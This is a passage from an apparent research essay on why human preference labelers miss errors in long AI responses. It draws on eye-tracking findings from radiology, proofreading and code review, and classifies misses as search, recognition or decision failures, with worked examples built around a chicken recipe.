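| Omission | Nothing about how to tell when the bird is done | None | No single place to look | No |
| False claim that reads normally | "Rinse the raw chicken to wash off bacteria" | The whole clause | Yes | Only if the labeler already knows better |

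A wrong word is the text error most like a nodule. A labeler can tell from the page alone that "roast" doesn't fit in a sentence about what to do before carving. But a labeler who expects "rest" may see only the first and last letters and fill in the others. The eye-tracking record would then show an ordinary fixation on the word, even though the labeler misread it.

The region where a fixation counts as inspection should be tighter for numbers than for words, because readers can rarely guess a number from context, and crowding makes the middle digit of "145" hard to make out when they look to one side. If the labeler looks only at the neighboring word, the researcher should record it as uncertain whether the labeler saw the number. Looking at 145°F isn't enough to recognize it as an error, because it is a normal temperature for other meats, though looking would probably be enough if the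 recipe said 4,250°F, which anyone who has used an oven would know was wrong.

With a contradiction, neither sentence is wrong when read alone. A labeler who reads step 2 but stops before step 8 has seen only half of the error and can't notice the conflict, so this should count as a search miss. A labeler who reads both may have forgotten step 2 by the time they reach step 8. The total time spent on each phrase won't show whether this happened. Going straight back from step 8 to step 2 is more informative because it suggests that the labeler was comparing the two. But a labeler with a good memory could notice the conflict without going back.

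An omission can't be a search miss in the usual sense because there is nothing to look at. A researcher could draw a region around the place where the missing advice belonged, such as the end of the cooking instructions, but a labeler can read that part without asking what is absent. A labeler would have to read the entire response to be certain that the advice was missing, but might suspect it just from seeing that Response B explains how to test the meat and Response A doesn't. Because comparing responses can reveal an omission in this way, the most useful region may be in the other response. Researchers should report omissions separately instead of fitting them into the three categories.

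No single word shows that the advice about rinsing chicken is false. Rinsing spreads bacteria around the sink, and food-safety agencies advise against it, but many home cooks do it and the sentence sounds sensible. The region has to cover the whole clause, because a labeler who sees only "rinse the raw chicken" might think the purpose is to remove bits of bone. A labeler who reads the whole clause but doesn't know the claim is false won't find out by looking at it longer. A dwell rule would classify the result as a decision miss, although the labeler had no grounds for rejecting the claim. For errors like this, a record of whether the labeler looked anything up is more informative than a record of where they looked on the page.

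If a study mixes these kinds of error, its overall share of search misses will depend partly on the mixture, so two studies could get different results from labelers who read in exactly the same way. A set with many contradictions will have more search misses because labelers can miss a contradiction by skipping either of two passages, while a set with many false claims will have more misses by people who read every word.

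### The same gaze record under three rules

The choice of region can change how a miss is classified, as an invented example shows. Twenty labelers read the chicken recipe, and all miss the wrong temperature. An accurate eye tracker shows that they fall into five groups. A researcher classifies the misses using three different regions: the number alone, the number plus the word before it ("reads"), and the 3-centimeter circle from radiology. The cut-off between recognition and decision misses is 600 milliseconds each time.

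| What the labelers' eyes did | Labelers | Number only | Number and word before | 3 cm circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped more than five lines above the number | 6 | Search | Search | Search |
| Stopped two or three lines above it | 5 | Search | Search | Decision |
| Rested on "reads" for 230 ms and skipped the number | 4 | Search | Recognition | Decision |
| Spent 220 ms on "reads" and 240 ms on the number | 3 | Recognition | Recognition | Decision |
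| Spent 900 ms on the number | 2 | Decision | Decision | Decision |
| **Share of search misses** | | **75%** | **55%** | **30%** |

With the strictest region, 15 of the 20 labelers count as never having looked at the error, and a developer would conclude that the main problem is getting people to read the last line. With the circle, only six count as never having looked, and the other 14 count as having seen the number and let it pass. The developer might then rewrite the instructions to say that factual errors matter more. That would not help the five people who stopped two or three lines too early, whom the circle counts as having seen the error because they spent more than a second on nearby lines.

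Changing the time cut-off has a different effect. If the researcher keeps the middle region but lowers the cut-off to 250 milliseconds, the three labelers who looked at both "reads" and the number move from recognition to decision. Recognition misses fall from 35 to 20 percent and decision misses rise from 10 to 25 percent, but search misses stay at 55 percent. The share of search misses depends on where the researcher draws the region, and the cut-off only divides up what is left. (A minimum time for counting a look at all, like the 160 milliseconds in PreferRead, would affect search misses, because it turns very short looks into no look.)

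Unlike the circle, the other two regions are reasonable choices for text. They differ only in how they treat the four labelers who looked at "reads" and skipped the number, who may or may not have made out the digits in their peripheral vision. Choosing one region after seeing the results could change the share of search misses by 20 percentage points, so it would be better to fix both regions beforehand and report that between 55 and 75 percent of the labelers who missed the error never looked at it.

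## How often radiologists miss what they never looked at

Researchers have tracked radiologists' eyes since the 1970s, so radiology has the best figures on how often trained people miss something because they never looked at it. In single images such as chest X-rays and mammograms, radiologists never looked at roughly a quarter to a third of the abnormalities they missed. In lung CT scans, where they scroll through a stack of hundreds of images, the share is about half. A long response is more like a CT scan than a single image, because the labeler can see only part of it at a time.

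### Single images

Some of the cancers that radiologists miss are invisible on the image, but eye tracking is informative about the others. According to *Why we still miss breast cancers*, nearly half of missed breast cancers are visible on an earlier image in retrospect.

In *What do experts look at and what do experts find*, Wolfe, Wu and colleagues (2021) tracked the eyes of 17 radiologists as they looked for masses in 80 mammograms, 60 of which contained one. Of the masses they missed, the radiologists had never looked at 25 percent, had looked at another 25 percent for less than half a second, and had looked at the remaining 50 percent for longer. The split was similar in the 1978 study of chest X-rays, where 30 percent of the misses were never looked at.

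Some of the older figures rest on very few misses. Wolfe and colleagues point out that an earlier mammography study with the same split used three experts, who missed only eight cancers between them, so the quarter they never looked at was two cancers. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* (Diaz, Becker and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 24 to 36 percent from older mammography studies. It also cites a finding that radiologists inspected only about half of a mammogram before deciding that it showed no lesion.

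The missed cancers may not have been in the half of the image that radiologists didn't inspect. If radiologists missed masses because they stopped too soon, they should have covered too little of the image on those trials, but Wolfe and colleagues found no evidence that they had. They also found that radiologists' eyes often came within 2 degrees of a mass and then moved elsewhere. One of the next three eye movements landed on the mass only about a third of the time. A radiologist can evidently search beside a mass without looking at it, much as a labeler can read the sentence about the thermometer and skip the number.

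### Stacks of images

A chest CT scan can contain 1,000 images. Williams and Drew cite an estimate that nodules between 4 and 10 millimeters across make up 0.01 percent or less of the scan's volume. Each nodule appears on only a few images, so it is off screen for most of the search. If a labeler has to scroll through a response, its last paragraph is also off screen for most of the reading.

In *Characterizing search, recognition, and decision in the detection of lung nodules*, Rubin's team had 13 radiologists read 40 lung scans containing 157 artificial nodules, each 5 millimeters across. The radiologists took 3 minutes and 16 seconds on average and, by the 50-pixel rule, searched 26.7 percent of the lung tissue. Individual radiologists found between 47 (30 percent) and 114 (73 percent) of the nodules.

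These figures imply that roughly 48 percent of the misses were search misses. Thirteen radiologists looking for 157 nodules had 2,041 chances to find one. They found 992 and missed 1,049. According to Wu and Wolfe, about 75 percent of the nodules came within the area that the radiologists searched, which leaves about 510 chances where the nodule was outside that area. The radiologists found two of those nodules anyway, so about 508 of the misses were search misses. The 75 percent is rounded, and the share of search misses would be 58 percent if the true figure were 70, and 39 percent if it were 80.

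The calculation can be written as a formula. Let *g* be the share of targets that come near a person's gaze, and *d* the share of those that the person reports. If people almost never find a target without looking near it, then

$$\text{search misses as a share of all misses} = \frac{1-g}{1-gd}$$

In the lung study, *g* was about 0.75 and *d* about 0.65, which gives a share of 0.49. The share depends on how well people recognize what they look at as well as on how much they look at, because the formula includes *d*.

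A radiologist who looks widely and recognizes most of what they see can still have a high share of search misses. One radiologist looked near 124 nodules and found 103 of them, yet about 33 of their 54 misses (61 percent) were search misses. Another looked near only 100 nodules and found 47, but search misses made up a smaller share of their misses, 57 of 110 (52 percent). A developer comparing labelers would learn more from the number of search misses than from their share.

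The formula also explains an odd result. Diaz and colleagues report that in searches of simple displays, such as arrays of letters, people never looked at the target in 75 to 85 percent of misses. This share is far higher than in lung scans, even though the displays are much smaller. People easily recognize a letter once they look at it, so nearly all misses are search misses.

How much radiologists miss also depends on how they move through the stack. Wu and Wolfe describe a 2013 study by Drew and colleagues, who recorded 24 radiologists searching lung scans and plotted which quarter of the image each was looking at as they scrolled. The radiologists fell into two groups. "Drillers" kept their eyes on one part of the lung and scrolled quickly through the stack, then moved to another part. "Scanners" looked all over each image and scrolled slowly. According to *Search of low-contrast liver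 lesions in abdominal CT*, drillers found more nodules, covered more of the lung and had a smaller percentage of search misses.

Drilling may not have caused the better results. Williams and Drew note that drillers also tended to read more CT scans each week, and that the sample was too small to separate the effect of drilling from the effect of practice. Drillers had more recognition misses than scanners, as one would expect if they saw more nodules but each only briefly. In scans of the abdomen and pelvis, drillers were no more accurate than scanners.

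The best evidence that people miss things in stacks because they look at too little is an experiment that changed how long they searched. In *Under-exploration of Three-Dimensional Images Leads to Search Errors for Small Salient Targets*, Lago, Jonnalagadda and colleagues had people search for large and small targets in single images and in stacks, some showing artificial breast tissue and others visual noise. A stack contains more information about the target, and both a neural network and a mathematically ideal searcher did better with stacks. People missed many small targets in the stacks, even though they easily found the same kind in single images. When the team told them to search for longer, these misses fell by 75 percent and false alarms did not increase.

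We can't conclude that 75 percent of the small-target misses were search misses. People who search for longer look in new places, but they also return to old ones and may recognize a target they passed over the first time. Still, people could find most of the missed targets with more time.

According to UC Santa Barbara's *Three-Dimensional Disadvantage*, people in the experiment looked through about half of the search area but reported exploring as much as 80 percent or more. Someone who believes that little is left to search has a reason to stop early, even if they aren't lazy. Twelve radiologists who read realistic artificial breast images also missed many small targets.

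Depth alone doesn't seem to be the cause. *Comparative observer effects in 2D and 3D localization tasks* reports that people used the available information about small targets more efficiently in stacks than in single images. Its images took up a much smaller part of the visual field than those in Lago's work, which could span 30 degrees. Small targets in a stack are apparently hard to find when the area is too wide to take in without moving the eyes. Text always meets this condition, since a reader takes in only a short stretch of one line at a time.

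The table compares the share of search misses in these and a few related tasks. The figures for the two kinds of breast target and for the colon examination come from Williams and Drew. In the colon examination, the viewer moves through a computer reconstruction of the colon's interior.

| What people searched | Misses that they had never looked at |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (1978 study) | 30% |
| Mammograms (Wolfe and colleagues) | 25% |
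| Breast image stacks, for masses | A minority; most were recognition misses |
| Breast image stacks, for tiny calcium deposits | About half |
| Lung CT scans | About half, by the calculation above |
| Virtual flight through the colon | Almost none |
| Simple laboratory displays (Diaz and colleagues) | 75–85% |

The share of misses that radiologists never looked at rises from single images to lung scans, but the amount of material can't fully explain this. In the same breast stacks, radiologists had usually looked at the masses they missed, but had never looked at about half of the missed calcium deposits, which are much smaller. A mass is large enough to notice some distance from where the eyes are pointed, so it can draw them. The colon reconstruction also contains a lot of material, but the flight presumably carries each stretch of the wall through the middle of the view. Most of the misses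 there were recognition misses, so showing people everything didn't ensure that they noticed it.

### When radiologists had already looked

In a well-known experiment, 20 of 24 radiologists overlooked a gorilla in plain view in a lung scan. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, the gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule, the radiologists spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and 12 of the 20 who missed it had looked directly at it. Experience helped a little. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that none of the novices noticed the gorilla.

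Some of the radiologists may have missed the gorilla because they did not look at it, although the experiment is sometimes cited as if looking had nothing to do with the misses. Eight of the 20 who missed it did not look directly at it, so up to 40 percent of the misses could count as search misses if the region around the gorilla is drawn tightly. That is a higher share than in mammography, though the number of people is small and some of the eight probably looked close by.

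Radiologists have also objected that gorillas don't occur in lungs, so failing to notice one is weak evidence about real oversights. Wu and Wolfe agree and describe a laboratory task that avoids this problem. People searched for three particular pictures and, at the same time, for anything in three broad categories, such as animals or fruit. They found the particular pictures easily but missed over 30 percent of the category items, even though they knew to look for them. "Factual errors" is also a broad category, and a labeler told to watch for them still doesn't know what the next one will look like.

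Radiologists are also less likely to report an abnormality once they have found another in the same image. Adamo and colleagues write that such misses can account for up to a third of the errors in some kinds of reading. Researchers first called the effect "satisfaction of search" because they assumed that radiologists were satisfied with the first find and stopped looking. When a team tested this about 30 years later, radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with several abnormalities as on those with one.

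In most radiology studies, radiologists who missed a second abnormality had looked at it. Adamo and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists had looked at about 90 percent of the abnormalities they missed. In a chest X-ray study that Wu and Wolfe describe, 35 percent of the misses were recognition misses and 58 percent were decision misses. That leaves about 7 percent as search misses, in which the radiologist never looked at the abnormality. In some abdominal examinations, however, search misses were the most common kind.

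People may miss a second target because finding the first uses up attention and memory they need to find another. They are especially likely to miss the second target if they look at it within about 200 to 500 milliseconds of the first, and they do better when the experimenter removes the first target after they find it. Finding one target may also prepare people to look for more of the same, and they miss fewer second targets that resemble the first. A labeler who catches a spelling mistake might then keep checking the spelling and miss the error in the temperature.

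The original idea about stopping early has some support from laboratory searches. People who spent less time looking after finding the first target were more likely to miss the second, and they had never looked at about half of the second targets they missed. Adamo and colleagues suggest that these results may differ from those in radiology because radiologists know where abnormalities tend to occur, whereas targets in the laboratory displays can be anywhere.

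Preference labelers have more reason than radiologists to stop after finding one error, because radiologists have to report every abnormality. If Response B tells the cook to leave the chicken on the counter overnight, the labeler may choose Response A without reading further and never reach the part about the thermometer. Search misses may therefore be more common for second errors in text than for second abnormalities in radiology.

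Van De Luecht and Reed give incomplete search the smallest role. They reviewed lung nodule studies and concluded that it was not responsible for missed nodules. They note that radiologists rarely missed a nodule on a chest X-ray without having looked at it. Radiologists found about 80 percent of nodules in the first ten seconds, and covering more of the image after that made no significant difference. People who viewed the image in a fixed order covered more of it than people who viewed it freely, but they found no more nodules.

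That is reasonable evidence about chest X-rays, although it fits poorly with the 30 percent of search misses in the 1978 study. It doesn't extend to CT scans. Of the 25 studies in the review, 17 used X-rays, where the whole lung is visible at once. In Rubin's study of CT scans, radiologists who searched more of the lung generally found more nodules. The correlation was 0.62, so differences in coverage could account for about 38 percent of the variation in how many nodules they found. That figure is imprecise because the study had only 13 radiologists, and the more thorough ones may also have been better at recognizing nodules, but the result still suggests that incomplete search matters.

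When people look at something and still miss it, the miss is sometimes due to chance. *Errors in visual search* suggests that misses of clearly visible targets may be almost random, so a person who overlooks one may well find it the next time. People miss hard-to-see targets more consistently. In text, a clearly visible target might be "roast" where the recipe should say "rest." The wrong temperature is more like a faint nodule, because a labeler who doesn't know the right number will miss it every time.

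### When there is rarely anything to find

Most of the radiologists in these experiments knew they would find something. Three quarters of the mammograms that Wolfe and colleagues used contained a mass. In real screening, only three to five women in 1,000 have breast cancer, and radiologists call back about 100 in 1,000 for further tests.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and *Mammography to tomosynthesis* lists this among the well-established causes of missed cancers. Someone who has seen hundreds of normal images may want stronger evidence before calling the next one abnormal, and so dismiss a faint mass that they looked at. Diaz and colleagues describe rarity mainly as a cause of this kind of miss. Someone who almost never finds anything may also stop searching each image sooner, which would add search misses.

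Expecting targets to be rare may not be enough to produce the effect. Van De Luecht and Reed found that radiologists' expectations about how many images would contain a nodule did not change their accuracy, though they took 2.32 seconds longer per decision when they expected many. The difference may be because being told to expect few cancers has a much weaker influence than reading for a week and finding none.

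When capable models write the responses, a labeler may check dozens of quantities and find every one correct, and will gradually learn that checking rarely turns up an error. Experiments in which most images contain a target probably underestimate how much that labeler would miss. They may also misstate what share of misses happen because people never looked at the target, since people who expect to find something have a reason to keep looking.

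### Why experts look at less

Experienced radiologists tend to look at less of an image than beginners, and often perform better. This is partly because they know anatomy. Williams and Drew give the example of gallstones, which always occur in the gallbladder, so someone looking for them can ignore most of an abdominal scan.

Experts also learn a lot from the first glance. Williams and Drew report that radiologists look at 57 percent of breast cancers and 33 percent of lung cancers within the first second, too soon for a thorough search. Wu and Wolfe describe experiments in which radiologists saw each chest X-ray for a fifth of a second and classified about 70 percent correctly. In other experiments, radiologists who glimpsed a mammogram could tell better than chance whether it was abnormal, even when they could only guess where the problem was.

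The radiologists in Rubin's study searched about a quarter of the lung, but their gaze came near three quarters of the nodules, probably because the nodules drew their eyes. Williams and Drew note that a nodule seems to flicker in and out of view as the radiologist scrolls, while a blood vessel continues from one image to the next. Wu and Wolfe also cite Rubin's result as an example of knowing what not to look at, but knowledge of anatomy can't explain much of it. Rubin's team put the nodules at random places in the lung tissue, so a radiologist who ignored them while choosing where to look would have come near only about 27 percent.

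Looking at less is safe, then, when the person knows where the target must be or can notice it in peripheral vision. When neither is true, people can miss the target, as they did with the small ones in Lago's image stacks. They can also miss things when they are looking for something else. Van De Luecht and Reed remark that experts' efficient way of finding nodules doesn't help them identify other diseases in the same image.

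### From scans to long responses

Labelers have neither of the radiologist's advantages. A factual error can be in any sentence, and "145" doesn't draw the eye of someone reading two lines above it. A glance at a response shows its length, headings and lists, but not whether the temperature is right. Labelers who read three quarters of a response will probably come across about three quarters of its errors, whereas Rubin's radiologists came across that share of the nodules after searching only a quarter of the lung.

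People read text in order, so labelers mostly skip the end of a response, whereas the parts of the lung that a radiologist skips can be anywhere in the scan. A developer can therefore guess where search misses will occur without tracking anyone's eyes. The finding that people overestimate how much they have explored may also apply less to text, since someone who stops at step 5 of a recipe knows there are more steps, though they may not know how many words they skipped before that.

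The percentages themselves don't apply to labelers. Radiologists are trained to recognize their targets and are looking for them, while a labeler may not know the right temperature and is mainly judging which recipe is more helpful. The formula's *d* could therefore be much lower for labelers, and it will vary widely from one error to the next.

Suppose 100 labelers receive the chicken recipe and 80 of them read its last sentence. If that sentence contains an obvious error that 90 percent of readers notice, 28 labelers miss it, 20 because they never read the sentence and 8 despite reading it. The 20 search misses are 71 percent of the total. If the sentence contains the wrong temperature, and only 20 percent of readers notice, 84 labelers miss it and search misses are 24 percent of the total, even though the same 80 people read the sentence. Getting all 100 to read it would reduce the misses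 from 28 to 10 for the obvious error, but only from 84 to 80 for the temperature.

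## What proofreaders and code reviewers miss

Experiments with written errors are a better guide to what labelers miss than experiments with scans. People overlook many small errors while looking straight at them, so labelers who read every word would still miss some. Position also matters in longer material. Programmers reviewing several files were less likely to find one kind of defect when its file came last, though nobody has shown how often they missed it because they never looked at it.

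### A word printed twice

*Failure to detect function word repetitions and omissions in reading* (Staub, Dodge and Cohen, 2018) tracked the eyes of 51 students as they read single sentences. Some sentences repeated the word "the," as in "Amanda jumped off the the swing and landed on her feet." Others repeated the noun ("swing swing") or left out "the." After each of these sentences, and after correct versions of them, the students had to say whether anything was wrong. The other two thirds of the sentences were unrelated and came with ordinary comprehension questions, which gave the students a reason to read for meaning.

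The students noticed 90 percent of the repeated nouns, 68 percent of the missing "the"s, and only 46 percent of the repeated "the"s. They reported an error in 3 percent of the correct sentences. They knew by then that some sentences had mistakes, so people probably notice even fewer mistakes in normal reading.

Readers skip "the" about half the time, so Staub and colleagues expected students to miss a repeated "the" when they had skipped one copy and to notice it when they had looked at both. The eye movements only partly supported this.

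| Where the eyes stopped on the first pass | Share of trials | Repetition noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies of "the" | 20% | 66% |
| Second copy only | 36% | 46% |
| First copy only | 33% | 34% |
| Neither copy | 10% | 45% |

If every student had looked at both copies and noticed the repetition as often as those who actually looked at both, the miss rate would have fallen from 54 percent to 34 percent. Skipping a copy would therefore explain 20 of the 54 percentage points, or about 37 percent of the misses.

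This calculation assumes that students noticed more repetitions because they looked at both copies. Those who looked at both may simply have been reading more carefully and would have noticed more repetitions anyway, in which case skipping explains less than 37 percent. The error itself does not seem to have drawn their eyes, since the students looked at the first "the" about as often in these sentences (53 percent) as at the only "the" in correct ones (50 percent). On the other hand, the figures cover only the first pass, so a student who skipped a copy, went back to it and then noticed the repetition still counts as having skipped it, which makes skipping look less harmful than it is.

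In 87 percent of the misses, the student had not looked at one or both copies on the first pass, so a strict rule would classify them as search misses. But if looking at both copies would have prevented only 37 percent of all misses, more than half of those search misses would have happened anyway. A developer who learns that most misses are search misses therefore can't assume that more reading would prevent most of them.

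Students noticed the repeated noun about as often when they had looked at both copies (92 percent of the time) as when they had looked at only one (about 90 percent). They could evidently make out the other copy in their peripheral vision or by going back.

### How readers correct a slip without noticing

Staub and colleagues suggest that readers attribute a repeated "the" to their own eye movements. People often identify "the" before looking directly at it and then look at it anyway, so they are used to seeing the word twice when it appears only once. They also skip "the" by accident, so they can easily attribute a missing one to their own eye movements too. They rarely look by accident at a longer noun they have already identified, so they notice that "swing swing" is an error in the text.

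This explanation is related to the "noisy channel" theory, in which a reader works out what the writer meant from evidence that may contain errors. Huang and Staub (2021), in *Why do readers fail to notice word transpositions, omissions, and repetitions?*, describe the calculation behind it, which can be written as

$$P(\text{meant} \mid \text{seen}) \propto P(\text{meant}) \times P(\text{seen} \mid \text{meant})$$

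The first factor on the right is how likely the writer was to mean a particular sentence. The second is how easily a slip by the writer or the reader could have turned that sentence into what the reader saw. "Amanda jumped off the swing" is a likely thing to mean, and a small slip of the eyes could add a second "the." Both factors are high, so the reader settles on the correct sentence.

A labeler could miss a wrong temperature in this way only if they knew the right one. Someone who is sure that chicken is done at 165°F might misread 145 as 165 at a glance, though this is a guess, since the experiments used words rather than numbers. Someone who doesn't know the right temperature has no reason to misread 145°F, because the writer could plausibly have meant it.

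Huang and Staub report that when students missed the repeated "the," they spent no more time on either copy, and went back no more often, than when they read the correct sentence. The same was true of swapped words, as in "The boy on sat the school bus," which readers missed about 14 percent of the time. If readers had first seen these errors and then corrected them, we might expect their eyes to hesitate. The missing "the" was a possible exception, since students spent longer on the next noun whether or not they reported an error. But that noun also lacked the short, common word that always came before it in the other versions, which could have slowed them for other reasons.

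Staub, McMurray and Wickett (2024), in *Perceptual inference corrects function word errors in reading*, argue that readers correct these errors during perception, too quickly to interrupt the eyes. DiGirolamo and colleagues, by contrast, found that radiologists' eyes reacted to nodules the radiologists failed to recognize. If a labeler corrects an error during perception and spends only the usual quarter of a second on it, the gaze recording looks the same as it would for a correct word, and only the labeler's answer can show that they missed the error.

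### Knowing the rule and missing the error

Readers miss some errors that they would easily recognize if asked about them. In *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected* (Staub, Wolf and Dillon, 2026), 77 students read sentences such as "The editor of the magazines are reviewing the articles before publication," where "are" should be "is." They objected to only 22 percent of these sentences, and to 9 percent of the correct ones.

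Students spent about three quarters of a second longer on the incorrect sentence when they objected to it than when they accepted it. When they accepted it, they spent only about 20 milliseconds longer around the verb than in a correct sentence, and the researchers attribute even that delay to "are" being less predictable after a singular subject.

At the end of the session, 28 of the students were shown one of these sentences on paper and asked whether it was grammatical. Twenty of them (71 percent) said it was not and correctly explained why. The comparison is rough, because each student judged only one sentence and could take as long as they wanted. Still, the gap between 22 and 71 percent is large, and a labeler picking the more helpful response is more like a student reading for meaning than one checking a sentence's grammar.

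Slower readers noticed somewhat more agreement errors, with a correlation of 0.32. But slow reading doesn't guarantee detection. Huang and Staub tested 17 children aged seven and eight on the sentences about the swing. The children read slowly, skipped few of the critical words and often looked at both copies of "the," so they looked at the error more thoroughly than the adults had. Yet they reported an error in only 18 percent of the sentences with the repetition, about as often as in correct sentences.

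Rushing doesn't seem to be why adults miss these errors, either. Huang and Staub note that an individual reader reads a sentence at normal speed when missing an error in it. They cite other work suggesting that mind wandering contributes to missing much more blatant errors, such as words moved from one end of a sentence to the other.

### Errors in running text

Proofreaders have to find errors scattered through a longer text. In *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, Søby, Ishkhanyan and Kristensen (2023) gave 211 Danish high school students about 1,500 words of text containing 100 errors. The students read for comprehension and underlined every error they noticed.

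| Type of error | Share found |
|---|---|
| Words in the wrong order | 71% |
| Wrong verb form | 59% |
| Article or adjective that doesn't match the noun | 55% |
| Misspelling | 33% |
| **All errors** | **54%** |

Ignorance can't explain most of the missed grammar errors. In a quiz after the reading task, the students picked the wrong verb form in 1.5 percent of their answers, yet they had missed 41 percent of the wrong verb forms in the texts. They found 68 percent of the verb errors that changed how the word sounds, compared with 50 percent of those that didn't.

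The misspellings may have been hard to find for the same reason, as most of them barely changed the pronunciation. The students found only 21 percent of words that were missing a double consonant. They may also have missed some misspellings because they didn't know the correct spelling, as they got 12 percent of the spelling questions in the quiz wrong.

Søby and colleagues note that earlier proofreading studies in English found the opposite: readers noticed misspellings more often than grammar errors. In French research they cite, the result depended on the kind of misspelling. A scrambled word such as "toujousr" (for "toujours") attracted more attention than a grammar error, while a misspelling that sounded right attracted less. A typo that produces a non-word is easy to notice because no correct sentence contains it. Language models rarely make such typos, so labelers usually have to find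 errors in correctly spelled, grammatical sentences.

Søby and colleagues did not track eye movements, so we don't know how many of the missed errors the students never looked at. The students missed nearly half the errors despite having advantages that labelers lack. They were looking for errors, and there was one about every 15 words, which should have kept them alert.

### False statements that readers accept

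Readers also accept statements that contradict what they know. In the Moses illusion, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know the story is about Noah. Huang and Staub cite an eye-tracking experiment by Bohan and Sanford on similar errors of meaning. As with the repeated "the," the errors disrupted people's reading only when they consciously noticed them.

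The students who missed the agreement errors also read sentences describing nonsensical events, such as one containing "Tom tossed the ball his dog," which literally means that Tom threw his dog to the ball. They accepted about 30 percent of these sentences, perhaps because they mentally supplied the missing "to." *Eye-Movements During Reading and Noisy-Channel Inference Making* (Cutter, Paterson and Filik, 2024) found that where people's eyes landed in such sentences was related to whether they made this correction, and that people over 65 made it more often than people in their late teens and twenties.

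Huang and Staub describe experiments by Gibson and colleagues in which readers were less likely to give an implausible sentence a sensible meaning when many of the other sentences were implausible too. If the same is true of factual errors, a labeler who has just read fifty accurate responses will be inclined to mentally correct an error in the next one. This would add to the effect of rarity that radiologists experience. The evidence is indirect because the readers answered questions about what had happened in a sentence, and some may have noticed the mistake but answered according to what the writer probably meant.

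All these false statements conflict with something the reader knows, and most would make sense with one small change. A factual error that sounds right may not conflict with anything the labeler knows, so labelers probably catch such errors less often than readers catch slips and impossible events.

### The first pass through a program

Reviewing code is more like checking a long response, because the fault could be on any of many lines and each line may look fine in isolation. For *Analyzing Individual Performance of Source Code Review Using Reviewers' Eye Movement*, one of the first eye-tracking experiments on code review, Uwano, Nakamura and colleagues recorded five graduate students reviewing six programs of 12 to 23 lines. Each program had one logical defect, such as a loop that stopped one step too early. The students knew there was exactly one and had five minutes to find it.

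The students tended to look quickly through the whole program before returning to particular parts. On average, they had looked at 73 percent of the lines by the time they were 30 percent of the way through the review. The researchers measured a student's first pass as the time taken to look at 80 percent of the lines. Students whose first pass was much shorter than average took up to two and a half times the average time to find the defect, while those who spent longer on it usually found the defect faster than average.

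Uwano and colleagues think that a careful first pass helps reviewers pick out suspicious lines, and that reviewers who rush it dwell on correct ones. That is plausible, but the results come from only 27 usable recordings of five people. A student who was good at reading code might have made a steadier first pass and also found defects sooner. The experiment also mainly measured how quickly reviewers found a defect they knew was there. A labeler doesn't know whether there is an error, so a poor first pass is more likely to lead to a missed error than to a longer search.

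The interviews afterward help explain why people pass over a line. When the students saw only the code, they described their general approach, such as reading the main function first. When they also saw a replay of their own eye movements, they could explain particular decisions. One had not checked the condition of a loop. Another had looked at a section but assumed it was correct because it was written in the usual way. A labeler might similarly trust a sentence in a recipe because it sounds like other recipes.

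### When the defect comes last

Most code review tools list changed files alphabetically, so a file's name determines whether reviewers see it first or last. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) began by examining 219,476 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 138 GitHub projects. Files further down the list received fewer comments, even when the team controlled for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test. The correlation was modest (−0.20), and a file can receive few comments because it has few problems.

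The team then ran an experiment with 106 participants, most of them software developers. Each reviewed a change made up of five files, each 44 to 63 lines long. The first and last files each contained a defect, which the team did not mention beforehand. The team randomly assigned participants to one of two versions of the change, which had these two files in swapped positions.

One defect was in a discount rule. According to a comment in the code, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get 10 percent off, but the code left out level 2. The other defect was a missing "break," the command that stops a program from running on into the next case. This omission doubled the shipping cost for British orders.

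| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

In the first row, the share of reviewers who found the defect fell from 61 to 36 percent when it came last, a drop of about two fifths. Fregnan and colleagues report this as 64 percent lower odds of finding the defect, which doesn't mean that 64 percent fewer reviewers found it. With so few reviewers, the true difference could be anywhere from about 6 to 43 percentage points. The 9-point difference for the missing "break" could easily be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show whether position matters for that defect.

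Every reviewer had one defect in the first file and one in the last, which allows a comparison that the team did not report. Of the 50 reviewers who found exactly one of the two, 34 found the one in the first file and 16 found the one in the last. Reviewers were evidently more likely to find a defect in the first file, but they still missed 46 of the 106 defects there.

Position may matter more for the discount mistake because that mistake takes more work to find. The reviewer has to read the comment, understand the code and notice that the two don't match, while an experienced programmer can spot a missing "break" from habit. One participant who missed the discount mistake admitted not reading the comment carefully enough and added that nothing in the code looked obviously wrong.

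Reviewers missed defects in the last file, but the typical reviewer did not skip it. The software logged which files were on each reviewer's screen, and on average the first was visible for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, which is plenty of time to read 45 lines. However, a file can be on the screen while the reviewer is looking at another file or away from the screen, and the average may include a few people who barely opened the last file.

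Fregnan and colleagues did not track reviewers' eye movements or report whether the reviewers who missed a defect had spent less time on its file than those who found it. Their data are public, so someone could still make that comparison. Search misses would be the likely explanation if the reviewers who missed the discount mistake in the last file had that file on screen for only a few seconds, while fading attention would be more likely if they had it on screen for as long as everyone else.

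The sample leaves out some of the least thorough reviewers. Of the 372 people who opened the experiment, the team excluded anyone who didn't finish it and anyone who both left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes. Reviewers were also poor judges of what had influenced them. When asked whether the position of the discount mistake had affected their chance of finding it, 73 percent said no.

### Looking in the right place

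Several eye-tracking studies of programmers reading code with known faults disagree about how closely looking at a fault is linked to finding it. Lopez (2025), in *Challenging the Eye-Mind Link Hypothesis*, compared students who solved debugging exercises with students who got them wrong. Between 17 and 20 of the 30 students solved each of the three exercises compared. Maps of where the two groups looked were almost the same, and Lopez concludes that a student may look near the faulty line and still blame a different one.

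This is weak evidence. Each map combines the eye movements of ten or more people, so two groups can produce similar maps even if some individuals in one group never looked at the fault. Lopez compared the maps by eye, and a statistical test did find a difference between the groups in two of the three exercises. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* cites contrary evidence from a study in which reviewers who spent longer looking at faulty code found more bugs, though they may have looked longer because they had already found something.

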